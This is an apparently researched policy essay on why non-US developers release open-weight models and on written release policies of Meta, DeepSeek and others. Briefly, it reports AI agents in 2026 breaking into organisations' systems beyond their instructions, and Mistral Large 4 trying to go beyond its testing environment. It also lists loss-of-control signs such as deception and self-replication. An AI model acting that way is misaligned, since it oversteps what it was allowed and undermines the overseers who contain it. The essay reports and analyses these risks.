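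MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, said it published its MiniMax-01 models in January 2025 to encourage research on models that handle very long texts. It also expected that publishing would push its own staff to do better work.

### Customers abroad, income and scarce chips

Lin said he had asked some Korean developers why they hadn't built on Qwen, and they told him it didn't understand any Korean. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. By January 2026 the models covered 119 languages and dialects, and he said that anyone who didn't aim to help all of humanity might do better not to start. He also mentioned that much of the team's work is for Alibaba Cloud's customers. A company that gets used to a free Qwen model may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it, so giving models away can also bring Alibaba business.

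Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, argued for open ecosystems at Davos the same month. According to TechIntelPro's *Tencent Cloud CEO at Davos* (2026), he wants customers to choose among many specialised models. Several companies selling closed models could also offer that choice, so his argument is a stronger case for competition than for publishing weights.

The source for Liang's commercial reasoning is a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. The transcript circulated in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected questions and answers and cautions that Liang hasn't confirmed the recording.

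ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says DeepSeek makes most of its money from businesses, and infers that they pay to use models on DeepSeek's own servers. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy pays DeepSeek nothing. Liang reportedly told investors that this business could support a listed company even if technical progress stopped. He also said that no developer will keep very high profits, because rivals need only time and money to catch up. If he's right, DeepSeek loses little by publishing its models, since competition would take most of the profit from a closed one.

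The meeting also shows how DeepSeek's funding has changed. In 2024 Liang's hedge fund paid for everything and he had no plans to raise money. In May 2026 the company raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, 40% of it from Liang himself. He insisted that he could satisfy investors and still put research first. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) describes the same priorities. Liang's promise never to close the models, however, dates from before he had outside shareholders.

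Observers often cite the shortage of advanced chips as another reason for publishing weights. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) argues that American export controls forced Chinese companies to build models cheaply, and that publishing the weights lets developers around the world help to improve them. The executives complain about the shortage but don't give it as a reason for publishing weights. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that bans on chip shipments were. Lin estimated that the United States had between ten and a hundred times as much computing power, and said that serving existing customers used up most of what his team had. The connection is still plausible, because when a developer has too few chips to serve the whole world, people elsewhere can use its model if other companies host it.

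### How little they said about severe risk

Before late 2025, the executives barely mentioned weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control in their best-known statements. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement included nothing about safety or the stakes for humanity, only the aim of unravelling the mystery of AGI "with curiosity".

In November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, senior researcher Chen Deli gave one of the first public warnings from inside DeepSeek. He said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten many people's jobs within about ten years, and thought technology companies should warn the public.

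Safety was not among the four topics of the AGI-Next panel in January 2026, which were how companies' strategies were diverging, the next research breakthrough, AI agents, and whether a Chinese company could lead the world. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, came closest to the subject in a separate, mostly technical talk. He quoted an exchange with Kimi, his company's model, about why people should go on developing AGI. Kimi's answer was that stopping would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This is a reason to build AGI, but it doesn't address whether anyone should be able to download it.

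Liang went further than Yang in describing what he wants to build and said even less about the danger. He told investors that each DeepSeek model should first help the company develop the next one. He said progress might then become "non-linear", and he saw no ceiling to what larger language models could do. Many safety researchers worry about this sort of feedback because a developer could lose track of what its systems can do. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

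Founders are unlikely to share their doubts in an investor meeting, and Chinese companies also have reason to be careful about taking a position on a sensitive subject before the government does. Their silence about severe risk is therefore better evidence that it played little part in their public case for openness than that nobody at these companies thought about it.

### Two joint pledges

Some of the same companies had meanwhile made promises about severe risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only one from mainland China. MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, joined later, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

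The signatories promised to define *thresholds*, meaning levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. The text has no special rule for open weights, and mentions weights only in a commitment to protect "proprietary and unreleased" ones against theft. But the general promise is demanding for a company that publishes its weights, because it has to judge the risk of a model whose safeguards other people can remove. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a signatory that ignores them.

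In December 2024, China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance published a separate set of safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on the safety of advanced systems. The commitments don't specify how dangerous a model must be before a company keeps its weights private, so a developer could fulfil all of them and still publish the weights of every model.

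### What changed in 2026

Z.ai's releases show the change most clearly. In June 2026 it gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers and published the full weights three days later. Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson. On 23 November it launched GLM-5.4 without the weights. Willison (2026) quotes the company's promise to open-source them "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening".

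The word "necessary" makes the release depend on a safety task, at least on paper. Z.ai doesn't say in its promise what hardening means, who decides when it is complete, or what the company would do if it failed. If hardening means training the model to refuse dangerous requests, users can undo it with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model might last longer.

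When Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November, it acknowledged "the potential safety risks posed by advanced cyber and biological capabilities" and promised a more responsible approach to open-sourcing, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent had left hacking material out of Hy4's training and said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Moonshot had already limited the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

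Later in November, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, spoke at an event in Hong Kong. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI and had been on the AGI-Next panel in January, said that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where they could do harm. According to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, he added that all Chinese companies, and any other company that works openly, must take security and safety seriously. He also expected biological risks to be harder to control than cyber risks, because it is harder to tell legitimate research from misuse.

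This differs considerably from the usual Chinese case for openness. Yao accepts that a model's capabilities can make it dangerous and that publishing it brings a particular responsibility. He didn't conclude that companies should stop publishing. Inc. Russia reports that he favours a mix of open and closed models because he thinks it would strengthen defence. The outlet also says that Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba presented a report in Wuzhen that described AI's ability to design pathogens as a high risk to public health.

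Yao speaks for a very large company that earns most of its money outside AI and can afford to delay a release, so his views should not be taken as those of Chinese AI developers in general. DeepSeek, whose models are among the most widely used, adopted a written release policy only in December 2026.

### Do they think AI is safe, or does openness suit them?

Perhaps these companies regard AI as a normal technology that will cause some harm but whose problems engineers can solve as they arise. A columnist in the Indian newspaper DT Next argued along these lines in July 2026, writing that Americans treat the best models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, as something to sell and share. He had long wondered whether the Chinese position was sincere, since openness benefits companies that lag behind. Kimi K3 made him slightly more inclined to believe it, because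 Beijing let Moonshot publish the model even though it came close to the American frontier.

The more cynical explanation is that openness is a way for a weaker competitor to fight a stronger one. Free weights make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted by GZERO Media, says the developer also benefits from an ecosystem it didn't have to build by itself, which is particularly useful to "a company trying to catch or displace an incumbent". On this view, the executives don't need a firm opinion about danger, and they might say little about it because caution would mean giving up their main advantage.

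Kimi K3 doesn't decide between the two. Moonshot was still behind when it published the model, so both explanations predict what it did.

Each also fits some of the evidence poorly. Liang expects AI to speed up its own development with no foreseeable limit, and "normal technology" is an odd description of that. He seems to foresee an enormous change without finding it frightening, or at least without saying that he does. Yao's remarks don't fit a version of the view in which there is little to worry about, but they do fit one in which the risks are serious and developers can manage them with enough work.

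The cynical explanation can't rely only on how far a developer is behind the frontier. Meta closed its best model after the company had fallen behind. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max private in May 2026, decided in July to release the weights of its successor, and later launched a new flagship without weights. Alibaba's distance from the frontier can't have changed enough to explain all three decisions. Commercial plans may have played a part, and so may the government, since Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July and the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on dangerous AI tools in October.

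If openness is only a tactic for companies that are behind, developers should start closing their models as they catch up. Moonshot is now close enough to the leading developers to test this. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot nevertheless promised to publish the weights by 4 November. This is some evidence against the cynical view, but it isn't decisive, because closed laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, and a small company may need the publicity even when its model is excellent.

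Ding and Anderson present the reduced cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as a response to the ministry's proposal. But Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 took place in August, before the proposal, so the proposal can't have prompted it. The review followed a speech in which Xi praised open source but also warned about risks, and a summer of well-publicised AI break-ins that would have made any developer want to look responsible.

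A company would give the strongest evidence of sincere concern if it found a dangerous ability in its own tests, published the result and kept the weights private before any law required it, to its own disadvantage. It is not yet clear whether the delay in releasing GLM-5.4's weights reflects such concern. While the weights stay private, people who want the model have to subscribe to Z.ai's coding service, so the delay earns the company money whatever the reason for it. The safety explanation will seem credible if Z.ai publishes the weights with tests showing what the hardening changed and that it survives attempts to remove it. If the weights appear months later, with no results and a newer model already on sale, it will be hard to believe that safety was the main reason for the wait.

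## What developers in Europe, the Gulf, other parts of Asia and Canada say

Developers of open-weight models outside the United States and China often talk about their worry that foreign companies or governments will decide which AI their countries can use, on what terms and in which languages. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in 2023, raises this concern about dependence most often. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* calls Mistral the only EU company with competitive language models.

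### Mistral's early case for openness

In late 2023, while EU governments were negotiating the AI Act, Mensch explained his position in a post on X, which FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique* translated into French. He supported strict product-safety law, arguing that the seller of a diagnostic assistant should have to meet rules that match the danger a badly trained one poses to patients. But he objected to regulating the general-purpose model underneath. He argued that governments ban malware and make networks harder to attack, but don't regulate the programming language C, which people can use to write it. He thought talk of "systemic risks" was very philosophical because it assumed exponential progress, while he expected diminishing returns from larger models.

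The comparison with C was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve. A capable model can supply skills an attacker lacks, whereas C only helps people who can already program. Product-safety law also doesn't cover someone who downloads a model to write malware, because they aren't selling a product.

Mensch also wrote that voluntary safety commitments had little value, but Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul about six months later. Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi also signed them.

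Also in May 2024, Mensch told TIME in *Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe’s AI Ecosystem*, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." He added, "I only see benefits." One benefit, he said, was in hiring, because many scientists missed the years when laboratories shared their results freely, and Mistral's aim of making the field more open appealed to them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek made much the same point about hiring two months later.

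Mistral put few conditions on its models at the end of 2025. According to heise online's *Mistral 3*, it released the 675-billion-weight Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. The company said in its announcement, also titled *Mistral 3*, that the future of AI should rest on "transparency, accessibility, and collective progress".

### What Mensch says about the closed laboratories' warnings

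Mensch has long distrusted the motives of companies that warn about catastrophe. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he called extreme risks science fiction and said American executives were using them as a calculated distraction, according to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea* (2026). Amodei had just published a long essay about biological weapons, loss of control and unemployment. Mensch thought the real danger was that a few American companies would gain enormous influence over what people think and how they vote. He said the people warning about extreme risks also control the tools that could give them this influence.

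By September, AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems, and Mensch's argument had changed somewhat. The day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, he told the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch agreed that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. He proposed containing and monitoring them, and mentioned that Mistral provides its business customers with systems for this.

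He expanded on this in an October interview with the radio station France Inter, which ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) summarises. He said agents had gone beyond their instructions because people had designed and supervised them badly. He added that AI is still software running on physical machines, and the operator can switch it off. He considers concentration the main risk, because two or three companies could end up controlling a technology that produces a large part of the world's economic growth.

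Mensch may be right that better containment would have prevented some of the year's incidents, but negligence is one of the more likely ways for a company to lose control of a powerful system. Mistral has seen similar behaviour itself. According to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that Mistral Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said the company had expected this and was able to stop it.

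Mensch's answer works much better for a closed model than for the ones he publishes, because Mistral can contain and turn off Large 4 only on its own servers.

### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral released Large 4, which it nicknamed Le Chonk, in stages. It opened an API preview to developers on 6 October 2026. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* gives 27 October as the date for the weights, but Mistral AI's changelog listed them only as "coming soon". According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, they appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights. It runs on eight graphics processors in the examples Mistral published with it, so a ministry or a large company could host it.

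In the weeks between, Mistral planned to give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities. Testing such a version before an open release is sensible, because people can remove the refusals from the public weights. Mistral said afterwards that testing with governments and companies had improved the model, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

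It is harder to tell whether the tests could have stopped the release. Mistral announced a release date before the tests had finished, and it doesn't appear to have said what result would have made it keep the weights private. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral as saying that the model's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, was still running during the preview and that it expected "large and rapid improvements". Anyone who tested the model in early October therefore tested a weaker version than the one people later downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a tiered system in which evidence of safety decides how openly a developer releases a model. Mistral followed the steps of such a system, but outsiders can't see how much the evidence affected its decision.

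Mistral advertises two cyber results that are hard to reconcile. It says Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the exercises. It also says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate Mistral has measured for an open model. The first result is meant to appeal to defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. But a criminal can ask for the same exploit and claim to be a defender. The refusal rate measures how the model treats requests that look malicious. It is weaker evidence of how the model treats disguised requests, and no evidence of how copies behave after users have fine-tuned the refusals away.

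Mistral accepts that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards in response. It offers a more capable cyber version only to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), these partners go through vetting and sign contracts that limit them to testing systems they own or have explicit permission to examine. Mistral therefore restricts access to its most dangerous product roughly as the closed laboratories do. The vetting and contracts do not apply to people who download the public version.

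"I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," Stock said on the day of the release, adding that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access". He thinks this protects users from a supplier who might cut them off, and it also lets anyone else use the model. This position is more defensible than Mensch's 2024 claim that there was no risk at all, but Mistral now has to argue that the benefits are worth the risk, which is much harder to show.

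### Dependence on American and Chinese models

Mensch told a French commission of inquiry in 2026 that the army shouldn't let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. He also claimed that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute saw a jump in cyber ability in Mythos Preview, which gives some reason to doubt this. A weaker model may well find a flaw when shown the right piece of code but be unable to search a whole system for it. And if Mensch is right, anyone who downloads one of those models and gets hold of the army's code can look for the same flaws.

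In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV called for the "disarming" of AI. Mensch replied that Europe's adversaries were using AI and threatening Europe, so it needed its own capabilities, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*. That week Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said that general AI or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon and that Europe had to have access to it. He gave a cure for cancer as an example of what Europe might otherwise miss. Lample's prediction is in tension with Mensch's view three months earlier that extreme risks were science fiction. People who expect superintelligence soon should be able to explain how it could go wrong, and not only the risk that someone else will own it.

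At a digital summit in Berlin later in the year, Mensch argued against building European applications on foreign models, a strategy that leading EU politicians had supported in September. According to DC News' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*, he called the strategy a complete trap because the United States or China could restrict exports of their best models. He thinks Europe has the talent to train its own models but lacks the money and computing power.

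The German search engine Ecosia switched from Mistral's models to Chinese ones. Its chief executive said the change halved costs and improved overall performance. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered that there is no trade-off between sovereignty and quality, though Ecosia's account suggests otherwise. Since August 2026, Mistral has also offered its customers other companies' models, beginning with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

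Export controls would affect these customers less suddenly than Mensch's warning suggests. If China banned the export of new models tomorrow, a European company could keep running its existing copy of GLM-5.3. It would not get the next version, and its copy would slowly become outdated. Since foreign open weights already protect a country from a sudden loss of service, it needs a developer like Mistral mainly to avoid falling behind over several years.

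### Apertus and the rights of the people who wrote the data

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. The model comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the developers also released the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. In their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), they say that other open models show poor respect for the rights of content owners and cover most languages poorly, and that they wanted to fix both faults.

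The Apertus team trained the model only on openly available data. Websites can use a small file to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone, and the team applied these requests retroactively, so if an owner objected in 2025, the team also removed older copies of the pages. It filtered out personal information too. To stop the model from reciting its sources word for word, the team left a small share of the words in each passage out of the training signal, so the model learns from the passage without learning to reproduce all of it. The training data covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

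The two faults the team set out to fix don't include severe misuse. But outsiders can inspect the model's training data, as they can with OLMo but not with Mistral's models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero on disclosing how it collects web pages for training.

### The Gulf, Korea and Japan

Abu Dhabi's government funds TII, a research institute. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) says TII released Falcon to encourage open science and speed up the development of an open ecosystem. TII trained the early Falcon models mostly on English and other European languages, and didn't announce Falcon Arabic until May 2025. Prestige therefore seems to explain the first releases better than a need for models that Emiratis could use in their own language, although TII doesn't put it that way. TII signed the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't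 appear to have explained publicly how the risk of severe misuse affects its decisions to publish weights.

Naver, South Korea's largest search company, argued for national models in its *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on a mixture of Korean, English and computer code, and tested its knowledge of Korean culture as well as the language. The researchers hoped their work would guide other countries in developing "sovereign" language models. But HyperCLOVA X was closed, and customers used it through Naver's servers, so Naver evidently didn't think a sovereign model had to be public. A year later, it published the weights of some much smaller models.

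South Korea's government has also had to decide how much of such a model must be developed in Korea. In January 2026 it dropped Naver from a state-backed competition to build one because Naver's entry reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Other developers had seen the reuse of published weights as one of the main benefits of open release.

In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics runs LLM-jp, a project that had more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies when it published *LLM-jp* (2024). The participants aim to build strong Japanese models and to share the data and tools as well as the weights. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), written by some of them, describes a set of 1,800 questions that a model should handle with particular care, each with a suggested answer. They took the risk categories from English-language work but wrote the questions by hand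 to fit Japanese society. The set contributes to safety because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in English may do worse with Japanese ones. It concerns how a model answers ordinary users, and LLM-jp doesn't appear to have taken a public position on when a model would be too dangerous to publish.

### India and Canada

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model. Sarvam said at the time that citizens would get AI that felt familiar and that companies could use it without sending their data abroad. A month later it published Sarvam-M, a version of Mistral's Small model that it had trained further on Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Sarvam has since presented larger models that it trained from scratch. It doesn't appear to have commented publicly on severe misuse.

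Sarvam-M is a good example of how public weights can help a country that is only starting to train its own models. Sarvam built it on Mistral's public weights, so it didn't have to persuade Mistral to share them.

Cohere, in Toronto, sells AI to companies and governments that want to run it on their own servers. In March 2024 it published the weights of its Command R model under terms that let researchers use it for free but forbid commercial use. Customers get control over the model through a paid contract with Cohere, and the public download mostly serves researchers.

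Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told *The Guardian* in October 2023 that doomsday scenarios distracted from more immediate risks, above all large-scale misinformation. His view was close to Mensch's, although Gomez had much less reason to defend unrestricted weights. Developers can therefore have reasons to be sceptical about catastrophe besides publishing models. Companies that sell practical products to businesses may find such scenarios remote, or bad for sales.

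### Whether national control requires public weights

A country can run a model on servers within its borders under a private licence. That meets the most basic requirement for controlling its own AI, although these developers often speak as if such control requires open weights. The French armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models and software, and they would have the same control over their copy if nobody else could download one.

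A stronger argument is that customers can't be cut off from a model whose weights are public. Otherwise, a supplier can end a contract or go bankrupt, or a foreign government can order it to stop serving a customer. A large state could get nearly the same protection by negotiating a permanent licence and keeping its own copy. A small town, a university or a poor country usually can't negotiate such terms, so public weights are probably their only realistic option.

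The protection also depends on the licence. Anyone may run, alter and redistribute Mistral Large 4, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model itself as a service. A Polish ministry could run it on its own machines without asking Mistral, but a Polish cloud company would need Mistral's agreement to host it for fifty town councils, which is the kind of dependence Mensch warns about.

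The clearest advantage of public weights is that anyone can inspect them. A government can demand private access for its own experts, but then it decides who inspects the model and perhaps what they may publish. With public weights, a linguist can check how a model handles a minority language, and a journalist can check it for political bias, without permission from the government or the developer. But the weights reveal little about the training data, which is why an inspector can learn more from Apertus than from Large 4.

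Mensch's military argument, however, is a reason against open release. If Europe needs powerful AI because its adversaries have it, publishing the weights gives those adversaries the European model too. The argument therefore supports keeping the best military and cyber models private, within Europe, as Mistral already does with its specialised cyber version.

A country can therefore control its AI without letting everyone download it. Public weights make that control cheaper and extend it to people who could never negotiate a contract, but attackers can download them too. National control is a good argument for publishing models of moderate ability but a poor one for publishing a model with dangerous abilities, because the countries that most need such a model for their security could hold it privately.

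### Why they worry about different things

These developers worry mostly about harms that have already begun. Many languages have few good models, companies have trained on people's work without asking, and confidential data leaves the country whenever somebody sends it to a foreign service. A national developer can measure these problems and do something about them. The closed laboratories talk more about engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and systems that escape control. These would be far worse, but they are uncertain, and a Swiss or Indian developer can do little to prevent them while bigger companies keep developing AI.

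India gets most of the benefit of a model that works well in Hindi, but the whole world shares the risk that somebody uses a published model to make a weapon. A developer that thinks mainly about its own country will give that risk too little weight. The local concerns are still real, and Amodei's warnings don't address them, because a model could be safe from misuse and still leave a country dependent on one American company.

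It was also fairly reasonable for the developers of most of these models to say little about catastrophic risks. When the Swiss team published Apertus, anyone could already download more capable Chinese models, so its release probably added very little risk. Even so, Naver, Cohere and G42, another Abu Dhabi company, have written frameworks for severe risks, and Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

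Mistral can't easily argue now that publishing the weights of Large 4 added nothing for cyberattacks beyond what people could already download, because Mensch has told journalists that the model is "above the Chinese models on certain aspects, including cyber". Mistral's warnings and refusal figures for Large 4, as news.at and Arab48 report them, cover cyberattacks but not biology.

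## Written rules for deciding whether to release weights

Mistral doesn't appear to have said what test result would have stopped the release of Large 4. A written release rule is supposed to specify that in advance. Under a *fixed threshold*, a developer decides how much dangerous ability is too much and withholds any model that reaches that level, whatever its rivals have published. Under a *comparative rule*, the developer measures its model against other companies' models, so it may withhold a model in March and publish it in September because a rival has since published a stronger one. Most written policies combine the two.

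### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it still released the weights of its best models. Under that version, Meta's staff first list catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, they write *threat scenarios*, which describe how a particular kind of attacker could use a model to cause it. In one cyber scenario, a model breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. The staff then identify the tasks a model would have to perform in each scenario and test the model on them.

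The results put the model at one of three levels:

| Risk level | What Meta concludes about the model | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It gives no significant help with any threat scenario | May release it, with suitable safeguards |
| High | It gives significant help, but not enough to make a scenario possible | Doesn't release it, limits access to a small research team, and tries to bring the risk down to moderate |
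| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and safeguards can't prevent this in the planned form of release | Stops development and restricts access to a few experts |

Meta uses the same risk levels for hosted and downloadable models. But it judges a model together with the safeguards it plans to use, so the form of release still matters. A filter on Meta's servers might lower a hosted model's risk from high to moderate, but it has no effect on downloaded copies. Meta could therefore find a model safe enough to host but too dangerous to release for download.

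This is mostly a fixed threshold, because the scenarios describe harm in the world and don't mention rival models. But the word "uniquely" makes it partly depend on what other models can do. If an attacker could carry out a scenario equally well with a model that anyone can already download, Meta's new model doesn't uniquely enable it. The highest level can therefore get harder to reach as other companies publish stronger models, even if Meta doesn't change the wording.

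Whether help is "significant" is also a matter of judgement. Meta gives no number for it, and two careful teams could disagree about whether the same test results make a model moderate or high risk. For a developer of open-weight models, the line between moderate and high is the most important in the framework, because it separates the models Meta may publish from those it may not.

### Policies written mainly to keep weights from thieves

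METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, keeps a comparison of such policies called *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. They included Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Cohere, all of which publish some weights. None of the twelve was Chinese.

Most of these policies treat weights as something to protect from theft. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions. Google increases protection against theft as a model approaches these levels, because a thief could remove the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, credits Google with adding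 manipulation and misalignment to the risks the framework covers.

Google's reasoning about theft also applies to publication. If it's dangerous for one criminal group to steal the weights of a model at a critical level, it's hardly safe to give them to everyone. Google's framework therefore probably rules out publishing such a model, but this is an inference from a security rule. Since Google regularly publishes the weights of its Gemma models, it would do better to state the conclusion explicitly.

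Security rules can also depend on how a model compares with others. In an example framework for an imaginary developer, METR (2025) lists measures to protect unreleased weights, such as encrypting them and limiting which employees can access them. The developer may drop these measures for a model that is weaker than the open-weight models already available. This is reasonable up to a point, since nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free. But it means that another company's release can reduce the protection required for the developer's own model.

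China had a framework with fixed risk thresholds before any of its big developers adopted a release policy. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied it to recent models from different companies in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and AI systems that carry out AI research without supervision. Each area has a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that marks intolerable risk. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a model past a red line should not go ahead. The laboratory found that some models had passed yellow lines but none had passed a red one.

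### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the rules it applies to its own models. Liang Wenfeng had said in 2024 that the company would not move to closed models. The new policy keeps open weights as the default but allows exceptions. According to the Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek wants to manage the risks of releasing weights while preserving the benefits, and doesn't regard openness itself as a risk. The benefits it lists are similar to those in the American companies' July letter.

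DeepSeek assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It looks for signs such as deception, self-replication, seeking power, resisting changes to the model's goals, and improving AI systems without human direction. None of these dangers had come up in Liang's meeting with investors in May.

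#### What DeepSeek tests

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that they separate ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to poses a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted.

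The distinction between what a model is able to do and what it tends to do makes sense for loss of control, where the worry is what a model does on its own. It is much less useful for misuse of open weights. A user who wants help with a cyberattack can fine-tune the model until it tends to help, so only the model's lack of ability offers lasting reassurance.

DeepSeek tests every model whose weights it plans to publish with the service's filters switched off, because anyone who downloads the model will run it without them. This is much better than testing the chatbot with its filters on. But the model still has the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it, and published accounts of the policy don't mention a requirement to train those away before testing. If the testers leave them in place, the model may refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, and the test would then underestimate the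 danger of a copy without refusals.

#### The three levels

DeepSeek then compares the model with two sets of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that outsiders can use only through a controlled service. It does this separately for each kind of risk, and it ignores general rankings. A model can be mediocre overall and still be the best in the world at finding software flaws. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest account of the conditions at each level:

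| Level | How the model compares in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Passes the ordinary safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without filters, thought given to a staged release, and explicit approval from the ethics committee |
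| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | The same approval, and no release of weights unless the red-line analysis finds a documented margin of safety |

A *red line* is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, its staff estimate how much risk would remain after all safeguards and compare that with the line. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains the *margin of safety* as the distance between the two. At L3, DeepSeek therefore has to find that the remaining risk is more than barely below the line, and record the margin.

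The size of the safety margin and the position of the red line are less clear. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a report from a Bulgarian news site, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion. This is honest, because nobody has a good way to calculate the chance that a published model will lead to a pandemic. But uncertainty about the line makes the margin uncertain too. If experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten, a 20% margin on paper may not exist in practice.

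For each risk, DeepSeek's staff record how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how uncertain they are and why. They also record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. Few release policies mention cumulative risk. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have stated a limit for it, so the staff could record a high cumulative risk and still approve the release.

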